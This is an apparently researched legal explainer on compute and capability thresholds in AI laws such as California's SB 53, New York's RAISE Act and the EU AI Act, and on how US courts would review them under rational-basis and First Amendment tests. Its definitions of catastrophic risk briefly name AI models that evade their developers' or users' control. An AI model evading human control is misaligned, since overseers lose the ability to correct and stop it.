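# Legal tests for compute and capability thresholds in AI regulation

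## What do compute and capability thresholds do in AI law?

Several AI laws place extra duties only on the most advanced models, so legislators need a way to identify those models. A compute threshold identifies them by the number of operations used in training. For example, a law might cover any developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A capability threshold identifies them by what they can do, as measured by benchmarks or other tests. California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and South Korea have all enacted compute thresholds since 2024, and drafts in the US Congress contain more. Statutes usually call the models above the threshold *frontier models*.

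Crossing a compute or capability threshold is lawful everywhere, but it triggers obligations, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting serious incidents, that don't apply to a developer just below the threshold. A court hearing a challenge would have to judge that difference in treatment. American courts would mostly look for a reasonable basis for it, European Union courts would apply the principles of equal treatment and proportionality, and Indian courts would look for a real difference between the groups that is rationally linked to the law's purpose.

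### From arithmetic to risk

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters using data. Each arithmetic step in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs.

The figure 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as large. A good data-centre chip in 2023 had a peak rate of roughly 10^15 operations a second. Ten thousand such chips running constantly at that rate would reach 10^25 operations in under twelve days and 10^26 in just under four months. Real clusters run well below their peak, so real runs take longer or use more chips. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, put the cost of a run above 10^26 at more than $100 million at the prices of the time. The first model to exceed 10^26 was Grok 3, in February 2025, according to *AI’s Frontier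 Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in August 2026. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* put leading models at about 10^27.

Legislators are concerned with harm rather than compute itself, and the state laws define that harm with some care. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of California's enacted text, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades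 its developer's or user's control.

Training compute is a measurable proxy for capability, because models tend to become more capable as developers use more compute to train them. Capability is in turn a proxy for risk, because a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon poses little danger of that kind. Either relationship can fail to hold. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that definitions with nested proxies are especially prone to drift from their purpose, and cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. More concretely, the paper warns that as training methods improve, developers can build highly capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold covers a shrinking share of the models it was meant to cover.

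Legislators still choose compute because it is easy to administer. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and so knows early whether the law will apply. It is also a single number that outsiders can check. A capability test usually has to wait until the model exists, and people can then dispute which test to run. SB 53 builds this preference for easy administration into the California Department of Technology's annual review of the law's definitions. Three of the five factors the Department must weigh are whether a developer can tell before training that it is covered, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The other two are similar thresholds elsewhere and input from stakeholders. The factors do not include how closely the threshold tracks danger, although the Department must also check the definitions against the scientific literature.

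Lawyers call a rule *over-inclusive* when it covers cases that do not pose the risk it targets, and *under-inclusive* when it misses cases that do. A 65-mile-an-hour speed limit meant to prevent crashes is both. It prohibits an alert driver from doing 75 on a dry, empty road, which endangers almost nobody, and it allows a tired driver to do 60 in thick fog, which may well kill someone. Almost no one thinks this makes speed limits irrational. They are cheap to enforce, drivers know in advance what they must do, and the alternative, a rule like "drive safely", leaves everything to argument after the fact.

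A compute threshold makes the same two kinds of error. A developer could use 2 × 10^26 operations on an inefficient training run and produce a mediocre model that the law still covers. The threshold can also miss capable models. The Center for Data Innovation lists ways to get high capability without a large run by deriving a model from one that already has it. The best known is distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The think tank adds that newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer each query, which the training count excludes. California's legislature acknowledged this gap in its SB 53 findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed.

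### Where 10^26 came from

The compute threshold entered AI law through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" in two ways. The broad definition rested largely on capability. It covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts with weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. The second definition applied temporarily to the order's reporting duties, until the Department of Commerce wrote technical conditions. It covered any model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequence data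 using more than 10^23.

The 10^26 threshold began as a placeholder. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that no model on the market had crossed it and sees no strong technical basis for the figure. The timing suggests that the threshold was meant to catch the next generation of models, since there were no models above it whose danger anyone could have measured.

California's legislators used the same number the following year in SB 1047, a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version dropped the performance condition and required both more than 10^26 operations and a training cost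 above $100 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Suppose that in 2028 one developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations to train a model that performs as well as the best models of 2024, and another uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train one for $40 million because chips have become cheap. The May text covers both developers and the final text covers neither. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the May version as guarding against becoming under-inclusive as training improved, and the final version as guarding against becoming over-inclusive as compute became cheaper.

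The amendments would also have had a state agency set the compute figures from January 2027, while the dollar amounts stayed in the statute. A California State Assembly analysis describes an intermediate version that gave this job to a new Frontier Model Division. The final text gave it to the Government Operations Agency.

SB 53, the successor that Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the 10^26 threshold but with a different kind of justification. In a California Legislature analysis of an earlier version, the bill's author defended the threshold on the grounds that the companies above it "are spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on the most advanced models. This argument is about which companies can afford to comply. It fits the enacted finding that the law should track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies", and it would support the threshold even if compute were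 only weakly linked to danger.

### The lines in force and pending

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define a frontier model in almost the same words as California's earlier SB 53. The EU threshold is still 10^25 after the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text as of July 27, 2026. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree. In the US Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. The draft is 269 pages long, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. In July, they introduced a bill based on it, the FRONTIER Act.

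| Measure | Date | Trigger | Main duties | Who sets the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | More than 10^26; the heaviest duties also require revenue above $500 million | Transparency report at release; incident reports within 15 days; large developers publish and follow a safety framework | Legislature; Department of Technology may only recommend changes |
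| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same as California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement and share the regulator's costs | Legislature; a new office in the Department of Financial Services writes implementing rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Same as California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement and undergo a yearly independent audit | Legislature; the state emergency agency may recommend changes |
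| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Duties apply since August 2, 2025 | More than 10^25 creates a presumption; the Commission may also designate models | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Parliament and Council; the Commission amends by delegated act |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | In force since January 22, 2026 | At least 10^26, together with further criteria on how advanced and how risky the system is | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life; maintain a process for safety incidents | Government, by presidential decree |
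| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | 10^26 | In the July bill, outside evaluators assess models and company practices for catastrophic risk | Congress, if it passes |

New York adopted California's wording only when it amended the RAISE Act. The version legislators first passed combined the 10^26 threshold with a compute cost above $100 million and identified "large" developers by their total spending on compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amendments replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They also deleted a clause on distilled models.

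California and New York define "frontier developer" to include anyone who has started a training run and intends to pass 10^26, so coverage can begin before a frontier model exists. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. SB 1047 had a separate, lower number for fine-tuned models, but the current wording has a single total. It is unclear whether a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model must add the original developer's compute to its own. On a literal reading it must, in which case a modest amount of extra training on a large open model would make a small firm a frontier developer.

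### What the number settles in each law

SB 53's basic coverage applies to a developer if and only if it develops a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which makes it a "frontier developer". The model's capabilities and dangers don't affect this, and no official can add or exempt a particular model.

The state laws add a revenue floor for their main duties. In California and New York, only a "large frontier developer", meaning one above the revenue floor, has to write a safety framework, and the civil penalties for breaking the transparency and reporting rules apply only to these developers. A company with $50 million in revenue that trains a model on 2 × 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but the civil penalties do not apply to it if it fails to do so. A company with $10 billion in revenue has no duties under these laws if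 it never trains a model on more than 9 × 10^25 operations.

In the European Union, the compute threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that holds unless the affected party shows otherwise. A general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them. Its provider may argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, considering criteria such as parameter count, data, benchmark results and number of users. Both companies in the example above would start out presumed to have a systemic-risk model, and the Commission could also designate a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations.

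The American laws also involve capability thresholds, because the framework that a large developer must publish has to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The legislature determines which developers must have these thresholds, but each developer chooses what they are. California and New York can still fine a developer for breaking its own framework.

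Some policy researchers would drop the model-based trigger. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) argues that frontier rules should apply based on characteristics of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development or on compute. The revenue floors already partly do this.

### The October 2026 dispute over 10^25

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. The next day David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked its compute threshold in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He asked "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" and predicted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30 he added, EconoTimes reported, that large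 laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. The leading models are at about 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

Whether the bill would reach start-ups depends on whether it pairs the compute threshold with a financial one. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the company's June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations *and* either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If the draft bill keeps the financial condition, few start-ups would come close to meeting it. Under that condition, the bill would exclude the $50 million firm with the larger model from the earlier example,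 unless its research budget passed $1 billion. It would cover the $10 billion firm with the smaller model if enough of that firm's revenue came from AI. SB 53 does the reverse, covering the $50 million firm but not the $10 billion one.

Sacks has a better point if one takes "eventually" seriously. As compute gets cheaper, more developers will pass 10^25, until the threshold excludes hardly anyone who matters. The company-size test will then decide nearly alone which developers the law covers, and a government lawyer would have to defend that test. Anthropic's framework allows for this in part by suggesting that a capability threshold may make sense later, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

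Safety advocates criticized the same draft from the opposite side, mostly for reasons unrelated to the threshold. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports their complaint that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court of a foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe. One of their objections does concern thresholds. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) notes that the bill would preempt (displace) state frontier laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A federal threshold of 10^25 could therefore replace all three state thresholds of 10^26. Anthropic has since said that it will rewrite the preemption wording.

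### Who wrote the number

How a court reviews a threshold depends largely on who set it. When an American legislature puts a number in a statute, a challenger normally has to show that no conceivable legitimate reason supports it. Review is more demanding when an agency sets the number, because the court can examine the agency's record and explanation.

By that measure, the three state thresholds are well protected. An early version of SB 53 would have let the state attorney general adjust the law's scope, according to the legislative analysis that gave the author's reasons for the threshold. The enacted law only lets the Department of Technology report recommendations to the legislature, with the first due by January 1, 2027, and the 10^26 threshold stays in place until legislators vote to change it. New York's new office can write rules to implement the RAISE Act, but *Legal Considerations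 for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that a regulation generally cannot override a statutory definition, so the office presumably could not change the threshold either.

Executive Order 14110 and the final SB 1047 would both have let an agency set later thresholds. In the EU, Parliament and the Council wrote the current threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations into the AI Act, but the Commission must amend it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Act and any such delegated act could come before the EU courts separately. In South Korea, the executive already sets the threshold.

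No court appears to have ruled on a compute threshold as of early December 2026. Courts have had little opportunity to do so. SB 53, the oldest of the state laws, is eleven months old, and only the state attorney general can sue for its civil penalties. New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect. Whoever brings the first case will have to argue from decisions about other numerical thresholds.

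## Would a threshold written by a US legislature pass rational-basis review?

A threshold like California's would almost certainly pass. American courts apply rational-basis review to ordinary economic regulation, and businesses have rarely won under it since the late 1930s. A developer would challenge a state law under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment and an act of Congress under the Fifth Amendment, but the test would be the same. Courts apply stricter tests to laws that classify people by traits such as race or that burden a fundamental right. A threshold based on computing operations or revenue does neither by itself, though a duty to publish safety reports may burden free speech.

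### The test, step by step

A developer just above 10^26 operations that challenges the law must first show that the law treats it worse than a developer in a similar position, such as one just below the threshold. The court then looks for a legitimate purpose, which AI statutes easily meet with aims such as preventing mass deaths or sparing small firms compliance costs. Finally, the court asks whether any reasonably conceivable set of facts would make the threshold a rational way to pursue such a purpose. The developer has to negate every such set of facts, including any the legislature never considered.

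The U.S. Supreme Court already applied a strong presumption in the government's favor in *U. S. v. Carolene Products Co* (1938). Congress had banned interstate shipments of "filled milk", skimmed milk with a cheaper fat in place of the butterfat, and had written findings into the statute to justify the ban. The Court upheld the ban and gave the findings no extra weight, because it would have presumed the same facts without them.

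The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. Lee Optical Co.* (1955) shows how far the presumption goes. Oklahoma barred opticians from fitting lenses, or putting old lenses into new frames, without a prescription from an eye doctor or optometrist. The prescription was often unnecessary. A lower court found that an optician could measure a broken lens with a machine, and many prescriptions contained no directions for fitting. The justices accepted that the requirement might be "needless" and "wasteful" in many cases. They upheld it because the legislature "might have concluded" that customers needed a prescription often enough to justify always requiring one, and no one had to show that the legislature had actually concluded this.

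The opticians also complained that Oklahoma had exempted sellers of ready-to-wear glasses. The Court answered that reform "may take one step at a time", and that a legislature may address the part of the problem that seems most acute to it and neglect the rest. Courts have given this answer to claims of under-inclusiveness ever since. A developer above 10^26 therefore gains very little by arguing that the law misses a distilled model that is just as dangerous.

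A developer challenging a threshold could present good evidence that training compute predicts danger poorly and still lose, as long as the point was debatable. In Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery Co. (1981), the state had banned milk in throwaway plastic containers as an environmental measure but still allowed paperboard cartons. The trial court found that the ban would not achieve its environmental goals and that its real aim was to help the local dairy and pulpwood industries. The Supreme Court upheld the ban because the legislature could rationally have believed that it would work.

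The case closest to a compute threshold is probably the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc.* (1993), because the justices defended the law by treating one of its criteria as a proxy. A federal statute required cable systems to obtain a local franchise but exempted those serving only buildings under common ownership or management. Operators that connected separately owned buildings without crossing a public street still needed a franchise, and they sued. The appeals court told the Federal Communications Commission to supply facts justifying the distinction. The Commission replied that it was "unaware of any desirable policy" behind it, apart from a suggestion one of the judges had made.

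The U.S. Supreme Court still ruled for the government. It reasoned that common ownership might indicate a small system, or one whose customers could bargain through their landlord. It also imagined an operator who wires one building on a block and then connects the neighboring buildings for the price of a few feet of cable, shutting out competitors. The challengers had a good reply on size. Congress had dropped an older exemption for systems with fewer than 50 subscribers, which suggests that it did not care about size. The Court called Congress's actual motive irrelevant and said that the assumptions behind its own reasoning could be mistaken as long as they were "arguable".

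Justice Stevens agreed with the result but wrote that this kind of review is "tantamount to no review at all". He would have required more than a conceivable explanation where Congress burdens one group and spares a similar one. No other justice joined him.

In Heller v. Doe (1993), the Supreme Court held that a state need not produce any evidence for a classification and that judges must accept a legislature's generalizations even when they fit imperfectly. The Court added that a classification must have some footing in the realities of its subject. Challengers have often cited this requirement but have seldom won on it.

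### Why the exact number gets the most deference

Any numerical threshold treats nearly identical cases differently. If a court struck down a threshold of 10^26 operations because a model trained with 0.99 × 10^26 is about as dangerous, the same reasoning would invalidate a threshold of 0.99 × 10^26, then one of 0.98 × 10^26, and the legislature could never use a number at all. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) make the same point about a speed limit of 65 miles an hour rather than 66 in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, their comments to an expert panel advising the state. In *Beach*, the Court said that deference has added force when a legislature has to draw a line, and called the line's precise location "virtually unreviewable".

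Judges have no better method than legislators for picking the number. The usual formula comes from a 1928 dissent by Justice Holmes, which said that when a line must be drawn and neither mathematics nor logic can fix it exactly, a court should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". A threshold of 10^18 operations might fail even this test. A single good data-centre chip from 2023 performs that many in about a quarter of an hour, and nobody thinks the resulting model could help build a weapon. It is hard to call 10^26 very wide of the mark, because no developer had trained a model with that much compute until early 2025.

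Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia (1976) is an especially relevant precedent for choosing between compute and capability thresholds. Massachusetts used to retire its state police officers at 50 to keep the force physically fit. It retired Officer Robert Murgia four months after he passed a thorough medical examination. The state already examined its older officers every year, so it could have used those results instead of age. The Supreme Court upheld the rule because fitness declines with age on average and the state didn't have to measure it more precisely. A developer whose model was trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations but does badly on every benchmark is in Murgia's position. SB 53 gives the developer no opportunity to prove that its model is harmless, and rational-basis review doesn't require one.

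### Laws that failed

Laws occasionally fail rational-basis review. In Department of Agriculture v. Moreno (1973), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that denied food stamps to any household containing unrelated people. The legislative record suggested that Congress wanted to keep "hippies" out of the program, and the Court held that a bare desire to harm an unpopular group is not a legitimate purpose. The Court also rejected the government's argument that the rule prevented fraud, partly because the statute already had separate fraud provisions and because people set on cheating could rearrange their households while the very poor could not.

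The Court reasoned similarly in City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center (1985). A Texas city required a special permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities, but not for nursing homes or fraternity houses in the same zone. One of the city's concerns was that the site lay on a flood plain, but a nursing home there would have faced the same risk. The Court found that every reason the city gave applied equally to buildings that needed no permit, and concluded that the requirement rested on prejudice.

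Federal appeals courts have also struck down some purely commercial laws, but they disagree about whether a state may restrict competition solely to protect existing businesses. Three leading cases concerned state rules that allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell coffins. The Sixth Circuit struck down Tennessee's rule in Craigmiles v. Giles (2002), and the Fifth Circuit struck down Louisiana's in St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille (2013). Both courts found the health and consumer-protection reasons implausible and refused to accept protectionism alone as a reason. In Powers v. Harris (2004), the Tenth Circuit upheld Oklahoma's rule and held that a state may favor a local industry. The Second Circuit, which hears federal appeals from New York, has since agreed with the Tenth Circuit.

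California is in the Ninth Circuit, where the main precedent is Merrifield v. Lockyer (2008). The state required people who controlled mice, rats and pigeons without pesticides to get a pest-control license, which involved training about pesticides. It exempted people who controlled other vertebrates without pesticides, although they were more likely to encounter pesticides. The court struck down the distinction because the state's reason for requiring the license applied more strongly to the people it exempted.

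A small AI developer might argue that a compute threshold is protectionist, like the restrictions on coffin sales that some courts have struck down. Anthropic supported SB 53 and told legislators that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The developer could argue that the leading laboratories had turned their own practices into law to raise everybody else's costs. This argument is weak against SB 53 because the law's revenue threshold puts the heaviest duties on the largest companies. It would be stronger against a law with a compute threshold and no exemption for small firms, but the developer would still have to show that safety could not have been a reason for the law. That would be much harder than it was for the coffin sellers if the legislature believed the models could help someone make a biological weapon.

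### The gig-economy case

The most useful recent decision for California is the Ninth Circuit's *Olson v. State of California* (2024), in which Uber and Postmates challenged a law that they said singled them out. Assembly Bill 5, passed in 2019, applied a strict test that treated a worker as an employee unless the company proved three things about the relationship. Agencies that refer customers to service providers could use an older, more flexible test if they met eleven criteria, but amendments in 2020 excluded delivery and transportation companies from that exception. Uber argued that it had the same business model as Wag!, a dog-walking app known as "Uber for dogs", but that only Wag! could use the more flexible test.

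A three-judge panel let the suit go ahead in 2023. LexBlog reported the panel's view that a wish to harm a politically unpopular group is not a legitimate interest, which is the rule from *Moreno*. The plaintiffs had collected statements by legislators. *Ninth Circuit's Recalibration of Equal Protection Favors Businesses*, a note on the ruling by the law firm Taft, quotes one assemblywoman's tweet that using a smartphone app shouldn't let an employer misclassify its workers.

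Eleven judges then reheard the case and ruled for the state. Even if Uber and Wag! were alike in every relevant way, they reasoned, the legislature could have believed that transportation and delivery apps misclassified more workers than other apps did, and could rationally target the biggest contributors to the problem. Or it could have seen Uber as the pioneer of the business model and decided to address the problem where it began. The state didn't need data to support either belief. Whether the law would leave workers better off overall was, the judges wrote, "entirely irrelevant". They declined to consider the evidence of hostility, because a law with a plausible legitimate purpose survives regardless of how legislators felt. They also treated the federal and California equal-protection claims as substantially the same, so a developer would gain little by adding a claim under the state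 constitution.

The Ninth Circuit decided *Olson* on a motion to dismiss, so a court following it could reject a challenge to SB 53 without hearing expert testimony on scaling.

Uber had relied on *Fowler Packing Co. v. Lanier* (2016), in which the same court had ruled against California. The state had protected employers from certain claims but set cut-off dates that excluded three particular companies, and neither the state nor the judges could think of any reason for those dates. The judges in *Olson* distinguished that case because the 2019 law and its amendments covered whole categories of business, ten of them on the relevant list, from trucking to construction. An AI law would come close to *Fowler Packing* if it applied only to models whose training ended between two dates in the same month, and only one company had finished training a model in that period. SB 53 also covers rather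 few companies, but through a general rule that any company can meet or avoid.

### Three developers

Consider three developers that fall on different sides of SB 53's two lines.

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue last year | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 × 10^26 | $600 million | Full duties, including a published safety framework, backed by civil penalties |
| B | 0.9 × 10^26 | $600 million | None |
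| C | 1.1 × 10^26 | $400 million | Short transparency report and incident reports; no framework |

A is the natural plaintiff. It can object that B, with the same revenue, is exempt because of the compute threshold, and that C, with the same compute, has lighter duties because of the revenue threshold.

**The compute line.** A used 22% more compute than B, and some of the reasons legislators gave for SB 53 can't explain why that matters. The bill's author pointed to the hundreds of millions of dollars that companies above the line spend, and the findings mention sparing smaller companies, but A and B are the same size. The state needs a reason that concerns the models, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16, 2025 hearing, provides one. The committee wrote that progress in AI comes mostly from scaling, so the frontier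 models at any time are generally the ones trained with the most computation. If so, a line based on compute will pick out the most advanced models more often than not.

A could cite other passages from the same document. The committee quoted Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, in which he warned that smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous or more so. It also quoted the Joint California Policy Working Group, the expert panel he convened after the veto, which concluded that compute thresholds, if the state used them at all, would work best as "an initial filter" for finding developers who may need closer scrutiny. A might even show that B's model beats its own on every benchmark. None of this would be enough, because the court compares the class above the line with the class below it, and *Lee Optical* and *Murgia* allow a few mismatched pairs near the boundary. The panel's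 point about filters arguably helps the state, since the duties that follow from the compute line alone are light.

In early July 2025 the bill had no revenue test, and anyone who trained a model above 10^26 operations was a "large developer". That month, amendments by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a floor of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid placing "undue burdens on smaller startups". The committee noted that Anthropic had used the same figure in a transparency proposal, which the company published nine days before the July hearing. By the September 5 version, the floor was $500 million. In its second analysis, for a hearing on September 11, the committee listed the increase among several changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The same amendments created the two tiers, which give better-resourced companies the stricter duties and every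 developer above 10^26 at least the basic ones. Neither analysis gives a calculation behind either figure.

While SB 53 was pending, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to its revenue test. They wrote that the law should focus on "model risk, not developer size", and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with a powerful model. The state's own expert panel had called generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable" because they may miss small companies with risky models and catch large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. For example, a supermarket chain with $10 billion in sales and one model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations would have the full set of duties under SB 53.

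This is a strong policy criticism. A richer owner doesn't make A's model more dangerous. But the revenue threshold doesn't have to track danger, because its separate purpose is to limit the cost of the law, and a company with more revenue can generally afford more compliance work. *Beach* accepted small size as a reason for lighter regulation even though Congress seemed to have rejected that reason. The move from $100 million to $500 million was a political concession, but under the case law that doesn't matter either.

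A's best argument would borrow from *Merrifield*. A company short of money has less to spend on testing and security, so C may be more dangerous than A, in which case the state has put the lighter duties on the riskier developer. But the decision in *Merrifield* depended on the state having no other reason for the exemption, and there is an obvious reason for C's. C also still has duties under the basic tier. In *Olson* the judges thought it relevant that the exempted apps still had to satisfy eleven criteria, and a California court could treat the basic tier the same way.

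Even if A won, it could end up with the same duties as before, because courts sometimes cure unequal treatment by striking the exemption instead of the rule. In Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants (2020), a free-speech case, the Supreme Court removed an exception to the federal ban on robocalls and left the ban in force against the consultants who had sued. A similar remedy here would extend A's duties to C.

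### What if the facts change?

A challenger would do better to concede that 10^26 operations was a rational threshold in 2025 and argue that it no longer is. *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924) supports this kind of argument. The Supreme Court had upheld rent control in Washington, D.C., as a response to the housing emergency after the First World War, and Congress kept extending it. In *Chastleton*, a landlord objected that the emergency was over. Justice Holmes wrote for the Court that a law whose validity depends on certain facts may cease to operate when those facts change, and the Court sent the case back for evidence on housing conditions. The Court repeated the principle in *Carolene Products* (1938), saying that challengers may attack such a statute by showing that the facts "have ceased to exist".

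The facts behind the 10^26 threshold have changed. According to a finding in the July 2025 draft of SB 53, the threshold "captures the current frontier" and reaches only developers who spend hundreds of millions of dollars. The committee appears to have deleted that finding in its markup, perhaps because it would not stay true for long. The leading models now use about ten times the threshold amount of compute, and a developer at 1.1 × 10^26 falls further behind the frontier that the law is supposed to track every year.

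State documents would help A make its case. The committee acknowledged in September 2025 that compute might not remain the best proxy for catastrophic risk. Arnold and Bernardo told the state's expert panel that any threshold "will inevitably become obsolete" and that updating it should be a core part of the design. If the Department of Technology tells the legislature for several years in a row that 10^26 is no longer a meaningful threshold, and the legislature does nothing, A can cite those statements as evidence that the threshold is out of date.

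The Supreme Court has also struck down a numerical coverage formula for being out of date. The Voting Rights Act required some states to get federal approval before changing their election rules, and it identified them partly by whether voter registration or turnout had been below 50% in the 1960s and early 1970s. In Shelby County v. Holder (2013), the Court held that Congress could not keep using data that old. But the decision rested on the equal sovereignty of the states, which a company can't claim.

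A bears the burden of proof and has to rebut every reason that could support the threshold today. One purpose of SB 53 is to reduce the absolute danger of a catastrophe, whoever is in the lead. Better training methods make A's case harder. If developers can get more capability from the same amount of compute, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations in 2029 will be more capable than the 2025 models that worried the legislature. It may be far behind the frontier and still be able to help somebody build a weapon. A would need evidence that models at that level had turned out to be safe, or that society's defenses had caught up. And with $600 million in revenue, A isn't the kind of small company the legislature meant to protect in its findings. C is closer to that description, but its duties are light and it faces no civil penalties, so it has little reason to sue.

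After losing in 1938, Carolene Products added vitamins to its filled milk and argued in its next prosecution that a lack of vitamins could no longer justify the federal ban. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 1944. The vitamins had answered the nutritional objection, but shoppers might still mistake filled milk for real milk, and that was reason enough for the ban. A developer challenging a 10^26 threshold would face the same problem, because removing one justification would leave the others in place.

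It is also unclear how much of *Chastleton* is still good law. *Carolene Products* allows courts to inquire into the facts, while *Beach* says that a legislative choice is not subject to courtroom fact-finding. The Court has never properly reconciled the two, and lower courts are divided. In 2009, the Tenth Circuit revived a challenge to Denver's ban on pit bulls, in which the owners alleged that newer science had made the ban irrational. The Ninth Circuit, where a suit over SB 53 would probably go, did not show the same interest in evidence in *Olson*.

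In Milnot Co. v. Richardson (1972), a federal district court in Illinois held that the ban on filled milk had become irrational, 49 years after Congress passed it. By then federal law allowed stores to sell imitation milk products that were nearly identical to filled milk, so the ban no longer protected shoppers from confusion. Similarly, A could plausibly argue that regulating it alone achieves nothing if the market were full of models that were trained with 10^25 operations, were as capable as A's, and that anyone could release without a safety framework. The state would answer that it may regulate one step at a time, and A would have to persuade a court that the legislature had had enough time to take the next step.

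## When would a US court apply a stricter test?

A developer that can't overturn a threshold may still be able to overturn the duties attached to it. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish information. Such requirements regulate speech, and the First Amendment usually requires the government to justify them with evidence, which rational-basis review does not. Developer A, which is above both of SB 53's thresholds, would therefore do better to challenge the requirement to publish its safety framework than to challenge the thresholds.

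### The tests for compelled disclosure

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that courts apply when a law requires a company to disclose information.

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* review | Commercial speech, if the required statement is purely factual and uncontroversial | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |
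| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is not more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Required statements that are not commercial speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

Most disclosure laws survive the first test and few survive the last, so the outcome often depends on how the judge classifies the speech. The core of commercial speech is an offer to do business, such as an advertisement. Courts disagree about how far the category extends beyond that.

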